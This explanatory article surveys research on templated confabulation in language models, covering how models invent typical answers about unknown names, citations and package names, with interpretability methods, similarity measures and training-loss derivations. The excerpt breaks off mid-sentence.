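# Templated confabulation in language models and what it reveals about their internal knowledge

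## Invented answers about unfamiliar names: background and terms

Confabulation, in a language model, is a fluent and confident answer that the model invents because it lacks the relevant fact. Questions about unfamiliar names readily produce it. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a 2025 lecture, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy asks two models "Who is Orson Kovacs?", a name he made up. Falcon 7B, a small and already old model, answers that Kovacs is an American science-fiction writer and credits him with a Hugo-winning story. In its second answer, he is a character in a 1950s television show, and in its third, a former minor league baseball player. ChatGPT, told not to use tools, answers that no well-known figure has that name and suggests that Karpathy may be thinking of Ernie Kovacs, a real American comedian.

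The instruction about tools matters because ChatGPT had searched the web when given the question alone. An ungrounded answer comes only from training, without search results or documents, so a model that lacks the fact must either decline to answer or invent an answer.

Falcon's three answers are false but ordinary, and Karpathy points out that they match the style of the answers in its training data. "Templated confabulation" describes invented answers like these, whose form and content are typical of the kind of thing being asked about, so that different unknown names get similar answers. *Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) prints Llama 3 8B's answers to questions about three made-up proteins, and in all three, the protein plays "a crucial role" in some biological process. The phrase is a description rather than an established term, and researchers variously call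 the pattern hallucination, fabrication or confabulation.

An entity is a named person, place, organisation or work. No model can hold facts about Orson Kovacs, who is invented, but models differ in whether they hold facts about a real minor league player or a little-read novel. Researchers therefore usually label an entity as known or unknown by asking the model questions about it and checking the answers.

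Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, count a reply as abstention if it gives no substantive answer and instead expresses uncertainty, claims inability, declines, or rejects the entity or the premise of the question. They distinguish abstention from refusing a harmful request, which a model can do even when it has all the relevant information.

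### Confabulation and errors despite knowledge

The term "confabulation" comes from medicine, where it refers to false statements that some patients with brain damage make to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. *The Character of Confabulation* applies a clinical distinction that Kopelman drew in 1987 between spontaneous confabulation, which is elaborate and confident, and the briefer wrong answers that direct questions provoke. It tests DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small model that can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning off, the model declined 69% of trivia questions. With reasoning on, it attempted all of them and confabulated on 66%, while its accuracy rose from 3% to 17%. How often a model confabulates therefore depends on more than how much it knows.

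A count like that doesn't separate confabulation from errors despite knowledge, where a model gets a question wrong although it holds the fact. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a way to tell the two apart. They reserve the word "hallucination" for confident wrong answers. They then repeat the question in variants that change the wording, the instructions or the settings for choosing tokens, without adding hints. If any variant brings out the right answer, they call the original mistake a "semantic illusion". If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty either, they call it a confabulation. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology, where it describes how people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's.

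Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with ten variants of each question. Across both models, 62% of the questions that the models first got wrong were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. When the researchers added an instruction that invited the reply "I don't know", the share of confabulations fell to 4%, and the share of questions on which the model expressed uncertainty at least once rose from 2% to 32%. The models can thus abstain on many of the questions for which they seem to invent answers persistently, if the prompt invites them to.

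Rewording a question is an imperfect test of what a model knows, because one more variant might have recovered the answer. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their confabulation rate as an upper bound on the knowledge that prompting cannot reach. Other kinds of question can reveal more. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) compares GPT-4o's ability to recall who wrote 9,108 academic papers with its ability to pick the right names in multiple choice. Free recall was close to zero for papers with at most two citations. Recognition across the whole set stayed far above chance, even with harder wrong options, so GPT-4o evidently retained some information about some of the authors it could not name. Gekhman and colleagues (2025), cited in *Before the Word* (2026), likewise found that a model can hold more factual knowledge internally than it expresses.

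Made-up names avoid much of this difficulty. No facts about Orson Kovacs exist for a prompt to recover, so a confident biography of him must be invented. However, a made-up name may differ from a real but obscure one in other ways, such as sounding odd, and a model may respond to the oddness.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. In Karpathy's lecture, a short exchange about the sum of 2 and 2 comes to 49 tokens, including the special markers that show whose turn it is. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

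The program can use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. For example, if a model gives "author" 30% and "actor" 25% after the words "Orson Kovacs is an American", with the rest spread thinly over thousands of other tokens, greedy decoding makes Kovacs an author every time, while sampling does so in about three runs out of ten. Falcon gave three different answers about him because its tokens were sampled. Getting the same answer every time under greedy decoding is therefore no sign that the model has learned the fact.

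A language model uses a stack of layers to turn tokens into probabilities. At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Researchers call the values of these numbers on a given input the model's activations. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers.

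Most layers in such models have two parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones through many separate units called heads. A small feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each position on its own. After the last layer, the model turns the list of numbers at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities.

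Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, traced how Gemma 2 recalls a fact about an entity, such as the director of a film. Early attention heads gather the whole name at its last token. Later heads pick out the relevant attribute there and move it to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Many studies therefore read the activations at the last token of the name. Others read them at the last token of the prompt, and the choice can affect what they find.

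Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, mostly from the internet. By the lecture's rough figures, this can take three months on many thousands of computers. The resulting base model continues text but does not behave as an assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on a much smaller set of conversations that people have written or edited, now largely with the help of other models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, usually follows.

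The result is a chat model, whose name often ends in "Instruct" or "IT". Gemma 2 comes in base and chat versions, and its developers explicitly trained the chat version to abstain where appropriate. Comparing the two can show whether something inside the model was present before that training.

### Reading and changing the activations

Studying a model's activations requires access to its internals, so most of the internal evidence on confabulation comes from small models whose weights anyone can download, such as Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which its developer, Anthropic, studied. All of these are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

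A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether the name in a prompt is real or made up. They often score it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

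A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies. Researchers often find one by taking the difference in means. They average the activations separately for prompts with unknown names and prompts with known names, then subtract one average from the other.

An example with a residual stream of only three numbers shows the arithmetic. Let the average at the last token of the name be (4, 5, 1) for unknown names and (1, 1, 1) for known ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Now take a new prompt whose activations are $r = (2, 1, 3)$. To read them along $v$, multiply the matching entries and add up the results:

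$$v \cdot r = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0 \times 3 = 2.0$$

The two averages read 6.4 for unknown names and 1.4 for known ones, so on this measure the new name looks known.

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, in order to change what it does. With a strength $\alpha$ of 7.5, the activations in the example become

$$r' = r + \alpha v = (2, 1, 3) + (4.5, 6, 0) = (6.5, 7, 3)$$

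and the reading along $v$ rises from 2.0 to 9.5. The later layers now work from the altered numbers, and the researchers watch whether the model abstains more often. A strength of 7.5 is about twice the length of $r$, the same proportion that Ferrando and colleagues used in Gemma 2 2B.

A push of that size complicates the interpretation. The natural range of an internal feature is the set of values that it takes on ordinary inputs, without intervention. If ordinary prompts in the example give readings between 0 and 8, then 9.5 lies outside anything the model normally encounters, and the change in its answers may come from computations that ordinary inputs never set off. Che and Li therefore also set the reading to a value $q$ that they have observed on real inputs. For a direction of length 1, the rule is

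$$r' = r + (q - v \cdot r)\,v$$

Adding $4.4v$ to the example raises its reading to 6.4, the average for unknown names, and gives (4.64, 4.52, 3). The third number stays the same because the third component of $v$ is zero.

Ablation and activation patching are two common, related edits. Ablation removes the activations' component along a direction, which in the example means setting $q$ to zero. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to see whether this changes the answer. For example, activations from a prompt about a famous player can be copied into a run of the same prompt about an unknown one.

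To compute a difference in means, researchers have to decide beforehand which two groups to compare, and the result picks up everything that happens to differ between them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such labels. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j + b$$

Each entry $j$ of the dictionary is a latent, which many papers also call a feature. It has a fixed direction $d_j$ and a strength $a_j(x)$ that varies from token to token, while $b$ is a constant. A latent "fires" on a token when its strength is above zero. In Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, the strength is zero unless it passes a learned threshold. Training minimises both the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty on the number of latents that fire. The penalty keeps the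 sum short, which makes it easier for people to interpret.

The network learns its latents without labels, and researchers name each latent after looking at the tokens on which it fires. A name such as "unknown entity" is therefore an interpretation that later tests can undermine. Steering works as before, with $d_j$ in place of $v$. Ferrando and colleagues found some latents that fire mostly on known names and others that fire mostly on unknown names. They asked Gemma 2 2B about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The model declined to answer without steering, but invented an answer when they strengthened the latent for known names.

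## What invented answers have in common

Falcon's three answers about Orson Kovacs have the same form but share very little content. The claim that confabulations are templated can therefore mean several things, some much better supported than others.

Invented answers may share a form. A biography has slots for an occupation, a nationality and an achievement, and a citation has slots for authors, a title, a journal and a year. A model can fill these slots differently every time and still produce answers that look alike. Invented answers may also share content, if a model keeps filling the slots with the same few names and details. Different models may also invent some of the same content.

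### Measures of similarity

A simple measure of shared form is the percentage of answers that fill a given slot. Measures of shared content have to capture how often the same filler recurs. If a model answers ten questions about the occupations of unknown people with "author" five times, "actor" twice, "baseball player" twice and "painter" once, the share of the most frequent answer is 50%.

That figure ignores everything below the top answer. The collision probability takes in the whole list. It is the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same, and if answer $i$ has frequency $p_i$, it equals

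$$C = \sum_i p_i^2 = 0.5^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.34$$

A model that always gave the same answer would score 1, and one that chose evenly among a thousand answers would score 0.001. The inverse, $1/C$, is about 2.9 here, so the model is about as repetitive as one that chooses evenly among three occupations. The formula overstates repetition in small samples because it counts each answer as matching itself. Comparing each answer only with the other nine gives 24 matches in 90 comparisons, or 0.27.

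Both measures depend on what counts as the same answer. "Author" will recur more often than "science-fiction author", and both will recur more often than the title of a particular invented story.

The same idea works for comparing two unknown names, or two models. If the second has answer frequencies $q_i$, the chance that one answer from each will match is $\sum_i p_i q_i$. This can't be larger than the average of the two collision probabilities:

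$$\sum_i p_i q_i \le \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_i p_i^2 + \sum_i q_i^2\Big)$$

The inequality holds because $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$ is never negative. It implies that if a model rarely gives the same answer twice to either of two questions, its answers to the two questions can't often match. This is useful because many experiments repeat a single question, whereas templated confabulation means giving similar answers about different unknown names.

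A high score also has to be compared with a baseline. Many real people with biographies online are writers or athletes, so correct answers about a hundred real people would also match each other in some cases. Invented answers are templated in a stronger sense only if they match each other more often than correct answers do.

### Shared form

The wording of a question often determines the form of the answer. If a user asks for authors, a title, a journal and a year, we should expect an invented citation to contain all four. Details that a model adds without being asked are more informative.

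Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, studied details of this kind in invented user profiles. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users, typically an occupation and one or two hobbies. The models then performed six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday gift, describing the user's apartment or writing a letter of recommendation. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims by how well the three facts supported them, and a human annotator agreed with its labels on 90% of a sample of 400.

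On average, 41.6% of a model's claims went beyond the evidence. Stereotypes made up 10.5% of all claims and other fabrications 31.1%. The researchers counted a claim as a stereotype only if it rested on the user's occupation or demographic group, such as the claim that a software engineer has a modern, functional apartment. Other fabrications can be just as conventional, so the low share of stereotypes does not mean that most inventions are unusual. In the letters of recommendation, 7.8% of claims were stereotypes and 40.4% were other fabrications. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the genre, since such letters have to praise specific achievements. The models credited users with exceptional leadership, for example, or with mentoring junior colleagues.

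The rate of invention also depended on how much the task left open. Unsupported claims made up 57.8% of the apartment descriptions, where the three facts offered little help, and 27.0% of the gift suggestions, where a model could use a stated hobby. The apartment descriptions also had the highest share of stereotypes, at 19.8%. The study's four categories don't record how often the same invention recurred, so the 31.1% includes both stock phrases and more unusual inventions.

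Invented answers can share a form even when their facts differ. *Synonymix* (2026), a project that simulates groups of people, used the open model gpt-oss-120b to write life stories for invented people. The stories had different facts but very similar structure and style, and several featured a fluorescent lamp and a kitchen floor. Prompting the model for less probable stories did not remove the resemblance.

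Some evidence also suggests that different models' invented citations share a form. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Naser asked ten models for references in four academic fields and looked up 69,557 citations in three databases. Naser then trained a classifier to predict from a citation's text alone whether the databases contained a match. The classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.83 on models whose citations it had not seen in training. Citations without a match listed fewer authors, and 5% of them used "et al.", compared with 22% of the matched ones.

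The labels in this study are noisy, which weakens the result. Naser counted a citation as hallucinated if its similarity to the best database match fell below a cutoff, and 58% of the citations in that group scored only just below it. When Naser had another model check 75 of these on the web, 71 were real. The classifier has therefore partly learned to recognise real papers that a model cited inaccurately.

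### Recurring names and settings

The most striking evidence of shared content comes from requests for fiction. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models for made-up experts, using 30 prompts that ranged from a biography of a marine biologist to a scientist for a thriller. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its responses. The prompts differ in subject and setting, so the name recurred across different questions. If each response names one expert, the collision probability, or the chance that two randomly chosen responses share a name, is at least $0.66^2$, or 0.44. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more repetitive, with Aris Thorne in 93% of responses. The GPT models favoured Elara Voss, which peaked at 23%.

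A second set of 30 prompts asked for two experts, and Claude often paired Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained these names for nine versions of Claude, in order of release.

| Claude version | One expert: Elena Vasquez | Two experts: Vasquez and Chen together |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 13% |
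| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 3% |

Each percentage comes from only 30 responses, so a single response moves it by about three points. Brzozowski and Chung take the downward trend as a sign that Anthropic actively suppressed the names from one release to the next. The rates alone don't establish this, because new training data could also have changed which names the model uses most, and the rate for Elena Vasquez was back at 30% in Opus 4.5.

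Brzozowski and Chung also argue that the models draw whole casts of characters together rather than one name at a time. Their figures support a modest version of this. Across the nine versions, the two names appeared together in 26 of the 270 responses. About 13 joint appearances would be expected if each version had drawn the two names independently, each at its observed rate for that version. The pairing is real, but the popularity of the individual names explains a good part of it.

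The same names now appear in scholarly records. Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, issues permanent identifiers for papers. Brzozowski and Chung searched it for two journals that do not exist and found 1,655 records of papers supposedly published in them. The records listed publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but server timestamps show that 99% of them were registered in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the search had not used her name.

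This confirms that the name turns up outside the researchers' own prompts. It also suggests that content varies more in practice, since 77 papers are less than 5% of the total. The name Liam Chen appeared on 74 papers, though the experiments had not identified it as especially common in any model's output. Whoever uploaded the papers fabricated them deliberately, so they are not evidence of a model confabulating because it lacked a fact.

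*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) found an even narrower repertoire in short stories. The study gave four models five variants of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Nearly all of the 20,000 stories named a character and a place, and 79% named a profession. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. In total, 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 such words, which also include Mara, Elara, "clockmaker" and "librarian". Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret", so the collision probability for its titles is at least 0.31.

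Hamilton and Mimno picked the 11 words because they were common in these very stories, which inflates the 88.3% somewhat. Still, the words are far rarer in human fiction. In a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, they occur about 82 times per million words in total. At that rate, at most about 5% of passages as long as the average generated story (640 words) would contain any of them.

The two researchers then looked for the source of these words in training data, which was possible only for OLMo 3, because its data are public. The name Elias occurs 2.7 times per million words in the novels, 52.7 times in the stories among OLMo 3's post-training data, and 2,428 times in the generated stories. Post-training had several stages, and the share of stories with at least one of the 11 words rose from stage to stage:

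- 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers.
- 8.0% in the preference data, which pair a better answer with a worse one so that the model learns to favour the better.
- 10.9% in reinforcement learning.

Hamilton and Mimno therefore point to preference data, of a kind that all current models have probably used, as the likely source. The evidence is suggestive but doesn't establish a cause. The words are denser in the preference data, but the supervised stage contained more stories with them, 2,092 against 548. Across all the stages, only about 4% of the stories had any of the 11 words, so their frequency in the data can't explain why they dominate the output, as Hamilton and Mimno conclude. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, and so towards harmless tales about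 lighthouses. Retraining OLMo 3 without the lighthouse stories would directly test whether they are the cause.

### Convergence between models

These two studies found different degrees of convergence between models. In the stories, models from four developers drew on the same pool of words, although which names they favoured varied by model. In the biographies of experts, each family of models had its own favourite name: Elena Vasquez for Claude, Aris Thorne for Gemini and Elara Voss for GPT. A model can therefore be very repetitive without agreeing with other models, and how far models agree depends on what they are inventing.

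An older experiment, *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), measured agreement in another way. Thirteen models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, wrote multiple-choice questions about concepts that do not exist and marked one of the four options as correct. One question was about which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the sacred texts of the "Zorban faith". Other models and, in a new session, the model that wrote the question then tried to answer it with the options shuffled.

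Leaving out refusals, the models picked the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In a variant, the writing model first explained the invented concept in a paragraph, then based its question on that paragraph. Agreement rose to 86%, although the answering model never saw the paragraph.

Answer length explains part of this agreement. For most of the models that wrote the questions, the option marked correct was the longest of the four in more than half of the questions based on a paragraph. But length alone cannot produce 86%. Three AI researchers who guessed at 340 questions did much worse than the models, and so did a method that scored each option separately and picked the one to which a model gave the highest probability. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models acquired common expectations from similar pretraining data. In support, they found that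 most models from before ChatGPT, even one with 20 billion parameters, scored close to chance. The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as the chat versions, so post-training isn't necessary for the effect.

The experiment shows that a model can often pick out the answer another model would call right, but not that the two would invent the same answer without a list of options. A model that chooses "The Rising of the Blue Comet" from a list of four might never have mentioned a comet without the list.

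The same reservation applies to multiple-choice questions about real subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of models agreed substantially more often than chance when both were wrong, and that more accurate models had more errors in common. But many models will choose the same wrong option if it is plausible, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) subtracts the agreement expected from the plausibility of each question's wrong options before comparing models.

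### Inventions about things presented as real

The main weakness of the evidence so far is that the strongest numbers come from prompts that ask the model to invent. A model writing a thriller is free to make up an expert, including the name, and doing so doesn't mean it lacks a fact. Someone who asks "Who is Orson Kovacs?" supplies the name and expects the truth, and the model can decline to answer. The name may also influence the answer, for example by suggesting a nationality. A model could therefore reuse Elena Vasquez in most of its fiction and still give varied answers about a hundred unknown people.

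The retired biologist Deric Bownds asked several chatbots what they could tell him about Deric Bownds, and described the results in *What six AI models do and don't know about me* (2026). DeepSeek got the outline of his career right but invented about a third of its account. It described his laboratory as working on salamanders, a well-known choice in vision research but not the animal he used. It also made him a co-author of *Molecular Biology of the Cell*, a famous textbook, and credited him with a nonexistent book on a theme very close to his own. Each invention is typical of a scientist like Bownds, as one would expect if the model defaults to what is usual for that kind of person. One answer from one model about one man can't show how often the same inventions would recur.

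Repeated sampling can, and the best data of this kind concern citations. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science, repeated each prompt several times, and found that half of the 331,809 citations were invalid. For each model and prompt, they computed a stability score:

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct titles}}{\text{total number of citations}}$$

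The ten occupations in the earlier example, with four distinct answers, would score 0.6. For every model, invented titles were less stable than real ones. DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest scores, 0.58 for real titles and 0.23 for invented ones, while GPT-5 scored 0.51 and 0.04. The score tends to rise with the number of citations, because a model that invents more titles has more chances to repeat itself, but this can't account for the result. Phi-4 invented 87% of its citations and scored only 0.007 on them. A model that rarely repeats an invented title on one prompt is also unlikely to reuse its invented titles on other prompts.

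These results are evidence against invented citations sharing whole titles, but less specific slots, such as dates and author names, show more regularity. Of the citations dated 2000, 28% were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, so the models' inventions lean heavily towards recent years. The models probably also know fewer recent papers, which would also raise the invalid share for those years. Xu and colleagues also checked published papers and found untraceable references, one of which listed "Alex Brown" and "James Wilson" as authors of an article in the "Journal of Software Engineering". They regard the generic names and plausible journal as typical of a language model.

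The experiment still differs from asking an open question about an unknown name. The prompt required an exact number of references and forbade apologies, so the models had no acceptable way to abstain. Some runs also had online search enabled, but this did not consistently change the rate of invention.

Naser's data are consistent with these results. Titles that a model gave in only one of three repeats matched a real work 29% of the time, compared with 89% for titles that came up at least twice. Agreement between models showed a similar pattern, with 17% of titles matched when only one model gave them and 87% when two did. The exact percentages are unreliable because many of the unmatched citations were probably real, but clearly most titles that recur are real. Some methods for detecting confabulation rely on this, and they become unreliable when a model repeats its inventions.

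Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tried to provoke the same fabrication twice. They removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked the models to supply it. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was a fabrication. The titles the models gave for these had an average similarity of 0.34 to the earlier fabrications, on a scale from 0 to 1 that compares sequences of characters. This is a weak resemblance, since even unrelated titles have some characters in common. The test doesn't measure how often a model repeats itself, because nobody knows which models, if any, produced the earlier fabrications.

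The study by Topaz and colleagues also shows that a model can invent only the details it doesn't know. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal was correct in 97% of cases and the year in 96%, but the author list was correct in only 52%. When the list was wrong, the first author was typically right and the model had invented the others. These citations, like Bownds's biography, had a true outline with plausible additions.

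Models converge more on invented names of software packages than on invented titles. When models write code, they sometimes import packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register such a name and fill the package with malware. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) checked the package names in 199,840 pieces of code from five models against the public registries and found 104 invented names that all five models had produced. The models were answering practical programming questions, so neither a list of options nor an invitation to make something up can explain the overlap. Package names are probably easier to converge on than titles because they are short and usually describe what the package does.

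Most invented names of this kind still come from only one model each. In the 2024 study that Churilov replicated, Spracklen and colleagues found 205,474 distinct invented names across 16 models, and 81% of those names each appeared in only one model's output.

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent experiment for people. The examples in the literature, such as Falcon's three answers about Kovacs or Llama 3's three proteins with a "crucial role", are too few to give a meaningful collision probability. A proper test would ask a model about several hundred made-up names of varied origin, many times each, in a prompt that allows it to abstain. Researchers would code the occupation, nationality, period and main achievement in every answer, and compare the collision probability of each slot, within and between names, with that for real but obscure people. They would also need to report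 how often the model declined, because some made-up names seem more familiar to a model than others, and the remaining answers may come mainly from those names. The results on citations suggest that broad slots such as occupation would repeat often and specific details such as book titles rarely, but for people this is still a guess.

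## Why a missing fact is replaced by a typical one

Pretraining penalizes a language model at every token, and the penalty is small if the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. Often the preceding text doesn't settle what comes next, as with "Orson Kovacs is a". The model then minimizes its average penalty by predicting whatever usually follows in similar sentences, in the same proportions. An answer based on this prediction will be typical of its kind.

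### The best prediction without the fact

Suppose that the training text contains many sentences of the form "X is a ...", each about a different person, and that nothing in the names helps to predict the jobs. Let $p_i$ be the share of these people who have occupation $i$, and $q_i$ the probability that the model gives to it. If occupation $i$ comes next, the penalty is $-\log q_i$. The average penalty is the cross-entropy:

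$$L(q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i + \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The term $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ is the entropy of the real frequencies, which the model can't change. The remaining term is never negative. Since $\log x \le x - 1$,

$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i} \le \sum_i (q_i - p_i) = 0,$$

and equality holds only if $q_i = p_i$ for every occupation. The model therefore does best by reproducing the frequencies exactly.

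For example, suppose 30% of comparable people are footballers, 20% are politicians, and ten other jobs account for 5% each. A model that predicts these percentages has an average penalty of 2.18, using natural logarithms. Giving all twelve jobs the same probability raises the penalty to 2.48. An overconfident model that gives "footballer" a probability of 90%, and divides the rest among the other jobs in proportion to their shares, has a penalty of 3.21.

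If the model predicts the real percentages, greedy decoding calls every unknown person a footballer and is right 30% of the time. Sampling does so in only 30% of answers and is right less often, because the sampled job has to match the real one by luck:

$$\sum_i p_i^2 = 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 10 \times 0.05^2 = 0.155$$

This is also the collision probability from the previous section. Two sampled answers about different unknown people will match 15.5% of the time, as often as two such people really have the same job. Plain sampling from a perfect predictor produces typical answers that are no more repetitive than the truth. Many programs sample at a lower "temperature", which favours the more likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales, so "footballer" rises to 58% and each of the ten rare jobs falls to 1.6%.

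The model treats "I don't know" like any other continuation and gives it the probability it has in similar text. Before post-training, this probability is low because people seldom write a sentence about someone's job to say that they don't know it.

Once the model has written "footballer", that word is part of its input, so it next predicts what usually follows for footballers, such as a club or a position. The invented details therefore fit together. A detail with many about equally common values will rarely repeat across samples. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three wrong answers: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. With 365 equally likely dates, two samples would match only 0.3% of the time. Invented paper titles also rarely recur, presumably for the same reason.

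### Cues in the name

A name usually does carry some information. If $c$ is a cue, such as a first name that is common among women, the best prediction becomes

$$p(i \mid c) = \frac{p_i \, p(c \mid i)}{\sum_j p_j \, p(c \mid j)}$$

where $p(c \mid i)$ is the share of people in job $i$ whose names have the cue. Suppose that women's names belong to 10% of the footballers in the example, 30% of the politicians and 60% of the people in each of the other jobs. For an unknown woman, "footballer" then falls from 30% to 8%, "politician" gets 15%, and the other ten jobs get 8% each. Greedy decoding now calls every unknown woman a politician.

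Older open models clearly use cues of this kind. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, gave GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models incomplete sentences about made-up people. They looked for predictions that matched a known bias and ranked in a model's top three for at least five rewordings of the sentence, and collected 8,352 of them for GPT-2 XL alone. For example, a model may predict that Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of South Korea because the name looks Korean. The wording of the sentence can have a similar effect. "Adam Doe was born in" tends to produce "London", whoever the person is, because "was born in" and "London" often occur together.

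Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, controlled the strength of the cue directly. They generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people and trained small models, with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, on some of them. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined an attribute such as the birth city. Otherwise the attribute was random. If there are $K$ possible values, the best prediction for a new person gives the value tied to the surname a probability of

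$$\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{K}$$

As $\rho$ increased, the models became more confident in answers that fitted the surname, and larger models were no more resistant. Wang and colleagues call these answers hallucinations, but with $\rho = 0.9$ and 100 cities, the same guess would be right for about 90% of new people generated by the same rule. The model's confidence reflects a real regularity among surnames, although the model has no information about the individual.

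They also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller models on factual questions about real subjects. The models repeated an answer more consistently over ten runs when the names in the question and the answer appeared together in more Wikipedia articles. This is only a correlation, and it mostly concerns familiar associations rather than unknown names, but it suggests that strong associations also shape the answers of much more capable models.

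### How a model normally recalls a fact

The derivation shows what a model should predict if it lacks a fact. Successful recall is a useful starting point for understanding how a real model arrives at such a prediction.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which GPT-2 XL and GPT-J correctly completed with "Apple". They found three steps:

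- **Enrichment.** Over the early and middle layers, the residual stream at the last token of the name fills with information related to the subject. The early MLPs supply most of it.
- **Propagation of the question.** Attention carries information about what the sentence asks for, here the owner, to the last token of the prompt.
- **Extraction.** Later attention heads move the matching attribute from the name to the end of the prompt, as they do in Gemma 2.

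To observe enrichment, the researchers treated the activations at the name as if they came from the last layer and converted them into scores for words. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens came from a list of words that Wikipedia uses about the subject. To locate extraction, they blocked the last token of the prompt from attending to the name in a few layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%.

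These steps happen in different parts of different models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking early MLPs damages recall most in GPT models and Llama 3.1 8B, but that early attention matters more in Llama 3.2 3B and most Qwen models. It is therefore safer to use "enrichment" for the process without assuming which components carry it out.

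Extraction is also less selective than the three steps suggest. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, measured how much each part of Pythia 2.8B directly raised or lowered the scores of possible answers. When the prompt was about which country the Colosseum is in, some heads attended to the name and raised the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, including "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads attended to the words "country of" and raised the scores of many countries, whichever building the prompt was about. MLPs at the end of the prompt also raised many countries. "Italy" scored highest because both the name and the question raised its score.

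### What remains when recall fails

A simplified version of this sum shows what happens to an unknown name. Let the score of occupation $i$ be $b_i + s_i$, where $b_i$ comes from the question and $s_i$ from the name. The model turns scores into probabilities by

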